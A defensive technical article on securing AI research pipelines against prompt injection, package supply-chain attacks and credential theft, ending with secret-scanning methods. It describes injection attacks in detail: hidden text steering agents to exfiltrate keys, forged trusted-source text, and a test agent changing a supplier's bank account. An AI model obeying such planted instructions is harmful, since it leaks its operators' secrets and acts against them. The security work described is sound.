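# Securing research pipelines that read untrusted documents and call AI models

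## What a research pipeline reads, holds and runs

A research pipeline is software that collects papers, web pages, code or datasets, passes them to AI models, and stores or acts on their output. Research groups build such pipelines to follow a literature too large to read, or to pull the same figures out of thousands of papers. The security problem arises because the pipeline gives text by strangers to a model that follows written instructions, and does so on machines that hold credentials and run software by many outside authors.

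### A nightly job

Suppose a small group runs such a job unattended at two o'clock every night. One script fetches 500 papers and web pages on the group's subject, and another converts the PDF and HTML files to plain text. A model from a commercial provider summarises each text. An agent, meaning a model that can call tools such as a shell or a browser in a loop, then writes and runs analysis code on the summaries and the group's own data. Finally, the job commits a report to the group's GitHub repository, which also holds the pipeline's code.

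The job needs three credentials. A model API key lets it call the provider's model at the group's expense. A repository token lets it write to GitHub. A storage key opens a cloud storage bucket, where the group keeps the fetched files, the summaries from earlier nights and its unpublished data. Each of these is a secret, a string that the server accepts from anyone who sends it, so a thief can use a copied key from anywhere until the group revokes (disables) it. How much the thief can do depends on the key's scope, the set of actions it permits. Losing a token for one repository does much less harm than losing a token for every repository its owner can reach.

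Most of the code in the nightly job comes from other people. Python's installer downloads packages from PyPI, a package registry, which is a public server where developers upload packages for others to install. (JavaScript's equivalent is npm.) A package that the pipeline installs is a dependency. Most packages require further packages, called transitive dependencies, which the installer also fetches, so a group can easily run one without having heard of it. LiteLLM, which gives programmers a single interface to many model providers, can be installed either way. Some groups choose it as a model gateway, a server that holds the keys of several providers and forwards requests to them. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that others find it in their dependency tree because they installed an agent framework such as DSPy or CrewAI. If the nightly job uses DSPy, the installer therefore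 fetches LiteLLM too. LiteLLM then runs with the same rights as the group's own scripts, so it can read the group's files and settings and open network connections.

The pipeline is started by a workflow, a set of jobs that a service such as GitHub Actions runs automatically at a set time or when something happens in a repository. The workflow is defined in a file in that repository, so anyone who can change the file can change what runs alongside the three secrets. The pipeline runtime consists of the machines, processes, packages and settings in which the jobs run.

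Each run also leaves a trace, a structured record that often contains full prompts, tool calls and outputs. In the example, the trace goes to the storage bucket. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C advises developers to log enough to notice an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. But if the agent prints its environment settings while debugging, the trace will contain a copy of the keys.

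### Instructions inside the documents

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could follow instructions hidden in the text it was asked to process. Goodside asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence said to ignore the directions above it and print a taunt, and the model did so. Warning the model beforehand that the text might contain such tricks did not help. A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

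Goodside's example is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the application. The nightly job has no such input, except perhaps its list of search terms. It is exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never touches the application but plants instructions in material that it will probably retrieve. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and tried it on real products. Bing Chat could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and instructions on the page took effect even when a human reader could not see them. The researchers concluded that processing retrieved text amounts to running code from a stranger. The consequences they listed include theft of credentials and injections that copy themselves to further users like a computer worm. An attacker can also plant a short injection that instructs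 the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

Any one of the 500 documents in the nightly job can therefore carry an attack. White text on a white page survives the conversion from PDF to plain text, where it looks like any other sentence.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its vendor forbids. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that application developers who make this mistake dismiss prompt injection because they see embarrassing answers as the vendor's problem. Prompt injection is the application developer's problem, because it arises when an application mixes trusted and untrusted text.

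### Why the model has no firm boundary

One line of the summarising script joins the group's instruction to the text of a paper, and the script sends the result to the provider. The provider's software adds markers that label each part by role (system, user, tool output) and converts the whole into tokens, which are numbers that stand for short pieces of text. The model computes a likely next token from this single sequence, appends it, and repeats. It processes a command in the paper through the same computation as the group's instruction.

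Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar weakness in websites that use databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's name into a string, the visitor can type a command in the name field and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a model interface that would separate instructions from input text in the same way. One OpenAI model already did, and injections through its input text still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

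The role markers are the nearest thing to those slots. Developers train models to treat text marked as tool output only as information, and the training works to a degree. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained small classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Since only the markers differed, the classifiers could learn nothing else. They then marked real users' messages as tool output. In four models with public weights, the wording outweighed the marker, and the classifiers still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88% and that of "tool" never above 20%.

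The same measure predicted how often an agent would follow a planted command. The researchers had an agent summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a file of secrets, and they varied the words around the command over 1,000 attempts. The attack worked 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

The classifiers covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep the roles further apart. In a related test on six OpenAI models from 2025, five followed a plain injected command at most 2% of the time. But when the injected text imitated a more trusted source, all six gave up the file in 56 to 70% of attempts. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had memorised familiar attacks and had not learned to track where text comes from. Whether or not that is the whole explanation,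 a low failure rate on known attacks is weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones.

Researchers score how well a model separates instructions from data. The test used in *ASIDE* (2025), built on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. A parameterised query needs no such score because the database always treats its parameters as data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

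David C suggests thinking of a language model as a confused deputy, an older term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises planning for the worst case, in which whoever wrote the document has direct access to every tool the model can call.

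### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Planning for that case requires a way to tell which parts of a pipeline are dangerous. The simplest is Willison's "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The last condition is easy to meet by accident, because any tool that can make a web request can exfiltrate data, meaning send it to someone who should not have it. For example, the tool can request an image whose address contains the stolen data.

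Theft is all that the trifecta covers, as Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concedes. An injected command to delete the group's storage bucket needs no way out at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes this gap. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
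- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without human approval or some other reliable check. Starting a new session with an empty context resets the count. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

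One of Meta's examples for its Rule of Two is a research assistant that browses the web. It processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C), but it gives up access to sensitive systems and private data (B). It runs in a sandbox without saved logins and with little private information beyond the prompt. The nightly job is a harder case because nobody is awake to approve its actions, and Meta admits that the rule fits such background processes badly.

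Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can write only to places that do not matter. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but it depends heavily on how one reads B. An agent with no keys or private files can still write a false finding into the report. If the group acts on its reports, the report counts as a sensitive system, and the agent still has B.

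The table shows how both tests apply to the nightly job, assuming for now that each step holds only the credentials it needs. The last two columns show what injected text could steer, so they are empty for steps that don't run a model.

| Step | Reads | Needs to hold | Can send data to | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages | Code from PyPI | Nothing | Any address | No model | No model |
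| Fetch documents | 500 papers and web pages | Storage key | Any address, storage bucket | No model | No model |
| Convert to text | The fetched files | Nothing | Local disk | No model | No model |
| Summarise | Text of the documents | Model API key | Model provider | Untrusted content only | A |
| Run analysis agent | Summaries, the group's data, results of its own code | Model API key, storage key | Any address, through the shell | All three parts | A, B and C |
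| Commit report, save trace | Report and trace | Repository token, storage key | GitHub, storage bucket | No model | No model |

The summarising model is relatively safe because it has no tools and never receives the API key, which the script attaches to the request. The agent has tools and can access the key. Cutting its network connection would help, but if the repository is public, the agent could still leak stolen data by writing it into the report.

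The assumption about credentials is optimistic. If the group takes the easy route and sets all three secrets as environment variables for the whole job, every process inherits them, including the PDF converter, which needs none. Injected text can't steer the converter, but a malformed file may exploit a bug in it. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which Meta named its own rule after, fits that danger better. It allows browser code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. A C++ converter that opens untrusted PDFs with live keys in its environment combines all three.

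Checking each step separately is also not enough, because text moves between steps. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a firm's suppliers. Only one could read email, and it had no other access. Each agent followed the Rule of Two, but the team as a whole broke it, because text from an email could reach four agents that saw private data and could act. Alhindi sent the team an email with a hidden note for AI assistants and ran the test 40 times. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed a supplier's bank account. When Alhindi replaced the email agent with a plain parser that returned only fixed invoice fields, the note reached no agent in 40 runs. The test used one model and one email, so the rates mean little for other systems, but text follows the same route in the nightly job, where the summariser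 breaks no rule itself but passes its text to an agent that breaks all of them. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes the same problem with tool servers, where inspecting two sound servers separately misses the path from a web page through local files to the network.

### How one weakness leads to another

The risks from packages, keys and documents are connected. A poisoned package can read any secrets the runtime holds, and if one of them allows publishing, the attacker can use it to poison another package. Willison (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which attackers published two credential-stealing releases of LiteLLM, probably using a token they had obtained through Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process.

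A document can start the same sequence. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a web page, presented as an integration guide, contained instructions in one-pixel type. The model in Google's Antigravity programming environment read the page, gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through a browser. An attacker could target the nightly job less directly, by writing in a page it fetches that the analysis needs a package the attacker controls. If the agent installed the package, it could read the three secrets. The attacker could then use the repository token to alter the pipeline's code and perhaps any package the group publishes from that repository.

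Conversely, compromised software or stolen credentials can change what the agent reads. A poisoned package inside the converter can add instructions to the text of a harmless paper. A stolen storage key lets an attacker edit saved summaries that the agent will read in a later run. Removing the package and replacing the key would not undo that edit, which stays in the bucket until someone finds it.

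## Giving each step only the credentials it needs

Anyone who steals the nightly job's storage key can edit old summaries because the key grants read and write access to the whole bucket. The key also never expires, and every process in the job can read it. The group could have set this up differently, since whoever creates a credential chooses whose identity it carries, what it permits, how long it lasts, where it is stored and which processes can read it.

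### How attackers have used long-lived credentials

In *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, the Go maintainer Filippo Valsorda (2025) traced each of the 18 compromises he could find to the attacker's first unauthorised access. He excluded packages that were written as malware.

Phishing accounted for five cases. Five more began with a workflow trigger that gives a stranger's input to a privileged job. This is usually GitHub's `pull_request_target`, which starts a workflow with the repository's own permissions when an outsider proposes a change. A carelessly written workflow then runs the outsider's code. An exposed long-lived credential was the root cause in two cases and probably in three others. In two cases maintainers had handed control of a project to the attacker, and in the last case attackers could re-register expired domains and abandoned GitHub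 usernames.

That count understates the role of long-lived credentials, because Valsorda listed their theft as a contributing factor in all five compromises that began with a workflow trigger. The attackers ran code in a build job, copied a token from it and used the token for their next move. Ultralytics, a maker of computer vision software, was later compromised a second time through a stolen PyPI token. Stolen long-lived credentials therefore played a part in at least seven of the 18 cases, or ten including the three probable ones.

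Short-lived credentials would not have kept the attackers out of most of these projects, but would have made it harder for the attackers to move on to other systems or return a month later. Valsorda is lukewarm about the benefit, since an attacker who can already run code may find another way. The sample is also small and covers maintainers of published software, who attract a kind of attacker that a research group may never face.

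Phishing also threatens the nightly job, because anyone who takes over the group's GitHub or cloud account can issue new credentials. One npm maintainer was phished despite using one-time codes as a second factor. Valsorda recommends passkeys or hardware keys, which don't work on a fake site, for developer accounts and the email accounts that can reset them.

### Identity and scope

If a doctoral student creates all three of the job's secrets under personal accounts, nobody can tell from the service logs whether the student or the job took an action. The repository token may also give the job access to every repository the student can access. When the student leaves, the group must either break the job or keep a former member's account open. It is better to give the job its own identity at each service, such as a cloud role or a separate project at the model provider.

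A model API key lets its holder spend money and, at some providers, open files that other members uploaded under the same project. The nightly job should therefore have its own project, with a spending cap. The storage credential can also be much narrower than it is. The fetching step only needs to add files to one folder, and no step needs to overwrite a summary from an earlier night. If no credential in the job permits overwriting, an attacker who steals one cannot edit those summaries.

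The repository token is harder to restrict. GitHub Actions creates a token for each job, limited to the workflow's repository and the permissions listed in the workflow file. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* advises listing those permissions job by job, because a permission set for the whole workflow goes to every job in it. But GitHub does not limit a token to one folder, so a token that can commit a report can also commit a change to the pipeline's scripts. The group can get around this by writing reports to a separate branch and requiring human review for changes to the main branch, from which the scheduled workflow runs.

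If the report belongs in a different repository, the automatic token can't access it. A GitHub App, which is a machine account that an owner installs on chosen repositories, can supply a token instead. When GitHub (2026) changed the format of these tokens, it confirmed that they still expire after one hour and are still limited to certain repositories and permissions. However, the job needs the app's long-lived private key to obtain one. Valsorda points to a service from the security company Chainguard that issues short-lived GitHub tokens to jobs that prove their identity. The job then doesn't need the key, but its owner has to trust another company.

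### Where the key sits

Environment variables are named values that a process receives when it starts and passes to any process it starts. Most model libraries look for their key there, so they are the easiest choice. They are a poor choice for an agent, because a single shell command can print them all. Setting the variable only for the step that needs it prevents many accidents, but it does not fully separate the steps. All the steps of a GitHub Actions job share one machine, and a program left running by an early step may be able to read the memory of a later one. On GitHub's hosted service, each job gets a fresh machine.

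Child processes do not inherit a key stored in a file, but any program running under the same user account can open the file. On a lab server, the file also remains after the job ends, and people copy it into backups and container images. Credential-stealing packages search the usual paths for such files. In one of Valsorda's 18 cases, attackers extracted a GitHub token from the program that a project distributed to its users.

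A secret manager is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form, gives them to callers that prove their identity, and records who requested them. It also lets the group replace a key in one place. However, the program that fetches a key holds it in memory as plain text, where a poisoned package inside that program can steal it.

A credential-adding proxy keeps the key out of the agent's program. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a key. The proxy checks the destination, attaches the key and forwards the request, and the agent receives only the reply. If the agent follows an injected instruction to print its environment, the key won't appear in the output or the trace.

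The proxy doesn't protect the key if the group configures it badly. If it attaches the key to requests for any address, an attacker can get the agent to send a request to the attacker's server, then read the key there. If it runs on the agent's machine under an account the agent can control, the agent can read the key from the proxy's memory. This is a risk on GitHub's hosted Linux machines, where the default user can become administrator without a password.

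A well-built proxy prevents theft of the key, but the agent can still use the key's permissions through the proxy, so the key's scope has to limit misuse. An agent following injected instructions can still spend the model budget. If the proxy also serves the storage bucket, the agent can delete files unless the proxy or the key's scope forbids deletion.

### What a model gateway adds

A model gateway such as LiteLLM is a proxy of this kind that also lets an administrator issue each user or job its own gateway key, usually with a budget and a list of permitted models. If the nightly job's key leaks, the administrator disables it at the gateway, and nobody else has to change anything. The gateway also shows how much each job spent, which is hard to work out when several people share one provider key.

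The drawback of a gateway is that every provider's key now sits in one database or one server's settings, along with an administrator key that can issue more. Encrypting the database helps if someone steals a backup, but not if an attacker controls the running server, which must decrypt the keys to use them. The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were especially dangerous because a group that installed one on its gateway exposed all its providers' keys at once and had to replace them all.

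A group that uses one provider gains little from a gateway, since the provider's project keys and spending caps already do most of what a gateway would. A department with five providers and thirty users is probably better off with a gateway, because otherwise it has up to 150 keys on laptops and servers. It should then treat the gateway as the most sensitive machine it runs, and keep agents and unrelated packages off it.

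### Exchanging an identity for a short-lived credential

The storage key doesn't need to exist between runs. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard by which one service vouches for an identity to another, and the large cloud providers accept it from GitHub Actions. The exchange works as follows:

1. The group tells the cloud provider once which identities to trust, for example the nightly workflow on the main branch of its repository, and which role they may take.
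2. The workflow file gives the job the permission `id-token: write`. Despite its name, this permits no writing to the repository, only a request for an identity token.
3. During the run, the job asks GitHub for the token. GitHub returns a signed statement containing claims about the run, such as the repository, the workflow and the branch, and the service it is meant for (the audience).
4. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider, which verifies the signature with GitHub's public key and compares the claims with the group's rule.
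5. If they match, the provider returns a temporary credential with the role's permissions.

The audience claim prevents a service that receives the token from using it to impersonate the job elsewhere. Nobody has to store or rotate a key, and an attacker who copies the repository's saved secrets won't find a storage credential. Identity tokens can also replace the model API key if the provider accepts them. If it doesn't, the key remains long-lived and belongs behind the proxy.

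### Trusted Publishing

Package registries call their version of this exchange Trusted Publishing. It matters if the group publishes a package of its own. It also matters to the group as a user, because it governs who can release new versions of the packages the nightly job installs. PyPI offers it, and npm added it in July 2025. On 30 November 2026, *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026) proposed adding it to Swift's package manager, which supports only long-lived credentials.

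On npm, a maintainer registers the repository and the filename of the workflow that is allowed to publish. The blockchain developer Optimism moved its own releases to this system. It writes in *Stop rotating npm tokens, delete them* that the resulting credential works for one package, lasts minutes and is never stored. PyPI's tokens last at most 15 minutes.

After a maintainer enables Trusted Publishing on npm, ordinary tokens keep working until the maintainer disallows them, according to npm's current documentation, *Trusted publishers*. Until then, the feature only adds another way to publish. The 2025 launch announcement from GitHub, which owns npm, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, had said that npm would accept releases only from the authorised workflow once the feature was enabled. PyPI warns that removing someone from a project does not remove the trusted publishers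 that person registered.

### When the attacker is already in the job

PyPI's maintainers advise treating a trusted publisher as carefully as an API token. An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, showed why. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes, according to *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. npm accepted them all through the project's legitimate trusted publisher.

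*Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), by the build security standards project SLSA, explains how an attacker used a proposed change to a repository to publish directly to npm. A `pull_request_target` workflow ran the code in the change, which planted malicious files in a package cache shared with the release workflow. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the cache, and the attacker's code read the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish.

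Attackers had already used the same trigger and the same kind of cache poisoning to compromise Ultralytics. TanStack's short-lived token did not stop the attacker, who needed it for only minutes. npm still tells maintainers in its documentation that these tokens "cannot be extracted or reused".

PyPI recommends a separate publishing job that only retrieves the finished files from the build job and uploads them. This keeps installed packages from running where the identity token is available. It protects the token but not the files, because a compromised build job can still pass on a malicious file. npm advises against any caching in release builds. Valsorda found in 2025 that GitHub gave even most read-only workflows a token that could write to the shared cache, so read-only permissions are no substitute for avoiding caching.

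Attackers can also satisfy the registry's check without stealing a token. On 1 June 2026, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages carried a credential-stealing worm. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) found that the packages had passed every trust control. npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes how the attacker pushes a throwaway branch, adds a workflow with the same filename as the real one, and publishes from there.

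A maintainer can prevent this by adding a GitHub environment to the registered identity. An environment is a named set of rules that can restrict a job to protected branches or require a person's approval. The nightly job has the same gap if the group's cloud rule names only the repository, because anyone who can push a branch could then obtain the storage credential.

npm has also added a way to put a person between the workflow and the public. With staged publishing, a workflow submits a release and a maintainer approves it with a second factor. npm allows approval only after a malware scan, as announced in GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A maintainer can restrict a trusted publisher to staging, which partly answers Valsorda's complaint in 2025 that nobody could narrow what an OIDC token permits. Under that restriction, the TanStack attacker's 84 versions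 would have waited for someone to approve them.

For projects that still need tokens, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced tokens that cannot publish directly. These tokens can still move the labels that determine which version npm installs by default, so a thief could steer new users to an old release with a known flaw. npm's target date for ending direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication is January 2027.

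### The npm flaw of October 2026

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed SlugFest, a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). npm recorded the trusted repository by its name, although GitHub's identity tokens also carry permanent numeric IDs for the repository and its owner. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository and the old name became free, an attacker could register that name, add a workflow with the right filename, and receive a credential to publish the maintainer's package.

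Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, compared this to "a lock that checks the address on the door" and ignores who owns the house. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), Myers added that npm relied on the name only until the first release from that repository. The exposed packages were therefore those whose maintainers had set up Trusted Publishing, never used it from that repository, and then given up the name.

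Bloom still counted more than 1,500 such packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads. It carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories. A release made this way also carries a valid provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build process produced it. The attestation names the attacker's repository. Myers does not know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack. Adebayo (2026) writes in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom also reported blocking a customer's AI agent that tried to install one of the affected packages. This shows that agents encounter such packages, though an exposed package is not necessarily malicious.

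Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six further messages. On 2 October GitHub announced that a new trusted publisher expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and that the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub told Zorz that this "limits the risk" of trusting a name that changes owners. GitHub did not say in that statement whether npm had also tied older configurations to a permanent identity. A cautious maintainer can delete an old configuration, recreate it and publish within 48 hours.

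PyPI documents a similar weakness for projects on GitLab. PyPI checks the name of the GitLab user or group, so if someone deletes that account and another person registers the name, PyPI accepts the new owner's tokens.

### The nightly job before and after

The group can split the nightly job into separate jobs, each of which starts with a short launcher script that installs no outside packages. The launcher obtains a temporary storage credential through OIDC and copies in the files the job needs. It then starts the risky program (the converter, the summariser or the agent) in an unprivileged container that receives neither the credential nor the means to request another identity token. When the program finishes, the launcher copies its output to the bucket.

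The proxy for the model provider runs on a separate machine. The launcher gives the summariser and the agent a credential that works only at the proxy, for that night and up to a set amount. A program that broke out of its container could still reach the launcher's own credentials, so each job's role should permit only what that job needs.

| Credential | Before | After | What an attacker inside a container can still do |
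|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | A student's key with no expiry date, in the environment of every process | A project key with a spending cap, on the proxy only; the summariser and agent hold a one-night pass | Spend the rest of the night's budget |
| Repository token | A student's token for many repositories, in the environment of every process | The commit job's automatic token, for one repository, valid until the job ends; changes to the main branch need review | Put false findings into the report, which the commit job then writes to the reports branch |
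| Storage key | One permanent key that can read, change and delete everything in the bucket | A temporary credential for each launcher, limited to certain folders and unable to overwrite or delete | Corrupt that night's output, or leak the data that the launcher copied in if the container has a network connection |

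## Scanning code, notebooks and datasets for secrets

The split version of the nightly job protects its keys only while they stay where the group put them. A student testing the summariser on a laptop may paste the model API key into a script and commit it, or print it in a notebook that later goes into the repository. Secret scanning, an automated search of code, files, history or logs for strings that look like secrets, can catch such accidents. It is much less effective against an attacker who controls the agent, because the attacker can make the agent write a key backwards or put a space after every character, and few scanners will recognise the result.

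### How a detector recognises a secret

A fixed format is the most reliable clue that a string is a secret. Many providers start their keys with a set prefix, which scanners look for with a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. Key identifiers from Amazon's cloud service AWS, for instance, typically begin with `AKIA`. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 338 patterns for different providers.

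Some formats also include a checksum, a few characters that the provider calculates from the rest of the key. The scanner repeats the calculation and discards any string that gives a different result. With a 32-bit checksum, about one random string in four billion would pass. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, says in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that it uses checksums together with prefixes.

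Patterns can't find a database password, which has no fixed format, or a new provider's key before someone has written a rule for it. They can also miss keys they are meant to cover. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from scanners' own rules and changed the text around them. Many rules mark the end of a key with a "word boundary", the point where a letter or digit meets a character that is neither. If a key ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark follows, there is no word boundary between them, so the rule misses the key or cuts it short. In a scanner that Mishra wrote, the rule for each type of key caught more than 99% of keys in ten ordinary contexts but only 52% of those ending in a hyphen. The frequency of the fault varies by provider. One common token format never triggers it, while in another, one token in 64 does.

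Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, had a different fault. It accepted a match only if the next character was on a fixed list, which affected six of the nine key types it could detect. Groups that write their own rules should also be careful when fixing them, because Mishra's first fix looked correct but made two rules fail completely.

For secrets without a format, scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

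H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string's characters that are character i, and H is in bits per character. A string that repeats a single letter scores 0. A random hexadecimal key uses 16 digits (0 to 9 and a to f). If all of them occur equally often, each pᵢ is 1/16 and H is 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4.

A commit hash, the 40-digit identifier that Git calculates for each saved change, uses the same 16 digits as a hexadecimal key, and just as evenly. The counts can't come out exactly equal in 40 digits, so a typical key or hash of that length has an entropy of about 3.7 bits per digit, below the maximum of 4. Any threshold low enough to catch the key will also flag the hash, and research repositories contain many hashes that identify commits, datasets and model files.

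Entropy also ignores order, so the string `0123456789abcdef` scores exactly 4, more than most real hexadecimal keys. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, give the example of a random-looking 47-character string and `ThisIsAReallyLongString`, which both score about 4.1.

Scanners can narrow the search by checking nearby words. One rule that Basak and colleagues describe accepts any string of 40 lower-case letters and digits as a key for the sports app Strava, but only if the word "strava" is within 40 characters. This can still produce a false match when the word is there for another reason. TruffleHog, another open-source scanner, reported `add-a-file-using-the-` as a GitLab token because the string appeared in the address of a GitLab help page.

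In a live check, the scanner sends a key to its provider in a harmless request to see whether the provider accepts it. A successful check proves that the key works, but a failed or missing check proves little. GitHub offers no live check for generic patterns, and a scanner outside the university can't test a password for a server behind the university's firewall. GitGuardian counted 1.3 million secrets for which it had no check, and rated 17,000 of them critical. Live checks are unsuitable for keys in scraped web pages, since testing a stranger's key means using it without permission.

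Some newer detectors pass candidate strings to a trained classifier or a language model. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used regular expressions to find candidates and gave the model each one with a 200-character window of surrounding code. They tested on 3,000 strings, half of them real secrets. OpenAI's GPT-4o, shown a few labelled examples, found 95% of the real secrets (recall), and 93% of its alerts were real (precision). Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with public weights, did better after training on 24,000 labelled strings, missing 37 of the 1,500 secrets and raising 4 false alarms.

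The small model runs on a single graphics card, so a group can use it without sending possible keys to another company. But context can mislead any classifier that relies on it. A comment that calls a working key a test value may be enough, and whoever writes the surrounding text can also try prompt injection.

### Why a good scanner raises so many false alarms

Suppose a repository contains one million strings, and 100 of them are real secrets. A scanner with a recall of 88% finds 88 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.01% of the other 999,900 strings, it adds about 100 false alerts. Its precision is then 88 / 188, or about 47%, so more than half of its alerts are false.

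Precision falls as the group removes real secrets. Once the 88 secrets are gone, an identical scan returns only the same 100 false alerts. Teams therefore keep a list of dismissed alerts and review only new ones. The list should name individual strings, because an exception for a whole folder would also hide any real key added there later.

The same arithmetic shows why classifiers work best as a second stage. Rahman and colleagues' small model wrongly flagged 0.27% of harmless strings. If it examined all one million strings, it would flag 98 real secrets and about 2,700 harmless strings. If it examined only the 188 alerts and its error rates stayed the same, it would discard nearly all the false alerts and lose about two real ones.

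Real scans can be much noisier than the example. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, ran TruffleHog on copies of repositories from GitHub, GitLab and the Chinese service Gitee, then had two security specialists review 2,000 randomly chosen results. Fewer than 3.4% were genuine leaks. The rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72% of all detections, many of them commit hashes or default settings.

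### How the tools compare

Meli and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than 100,000 GitHub repositories contained leaked secrets. In 2023, Basak and colleagues compared nine scanners using SecretBench, a collection of 818 public repositories with 97,479 candidate strings, of which people had labelled 15,084 as real secrets.

Wang and colleagues ran a newer but much smaller test on 97 strings, a little over half of them real secrets. The tools tested included language models and their own detector, Argus, which uses several model-driven agents to examine each string, the text around it and where the project uses it. The table lists precision, then recall. For the 2023 test, recall is the share of distinct secrets that a tool found at least once.

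| Tool | Basak and colleagues, 2023 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub secret scanning | 75%, 36% | Not tested |
| Gitleaks | 46%, 88% | 79%, 46% |
| TruffleHog | 6%, 52% | Used to select the cases |
| SpectralOps | Under 1%, 67% | 71%, 79% |
| git-secrets | 5%, 21% | 71%, 64% |
| Whispers | Under 1%, 38% | 100%, 20% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 72%, 93% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason in steps | Not tested | 64%, 100% |
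| Argus | Not tested | 96%, 95% |

Gitleaks found 88% of the secrets in one test and 46% in the other, so neither figure reliably predicts what it will find elsewhere. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the secrets. *AssetHarvester* (2024) points out that SecretBench was built with TruffleHog and Gitleaks, which favours those two tools. It also found 86 secrets that the benchmark had missed. Wang and colleagues took all their cases from TruffleHog's results, so their test contains no secret that TruffleHog overlooked. Argus also starts from TruffleHog's results, so its 95% recall does not account for secrets that TruffleHog misses.

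Both 2025 tests used language models from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. When told to reason in steps, GPT-4o caught every secret but raised more false alarms.

Mishra compared Gitleaks, TruffleHog and the author's own scanner and found no statistically significant difference in recall. Each scanner either recognises a type of key in a given context or doesn't, so hundreds of test strings of ten types amount to only ten independent observations. Mishra also found that the scanner with the fewest false alarms on artificial test files did not have the fewest on 292,527 lines of real code.

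A group should choose a scanner by the kinds of secrets it holds, as Basak and colleagues recommend. In their test, Gitleaks reported only 18% of the distinct secrets that GitGuardian's tool found, though Gitleaks found far more overall. A second scanner can therefore catch secrets that the first misses, but it also adds its own false alarms.

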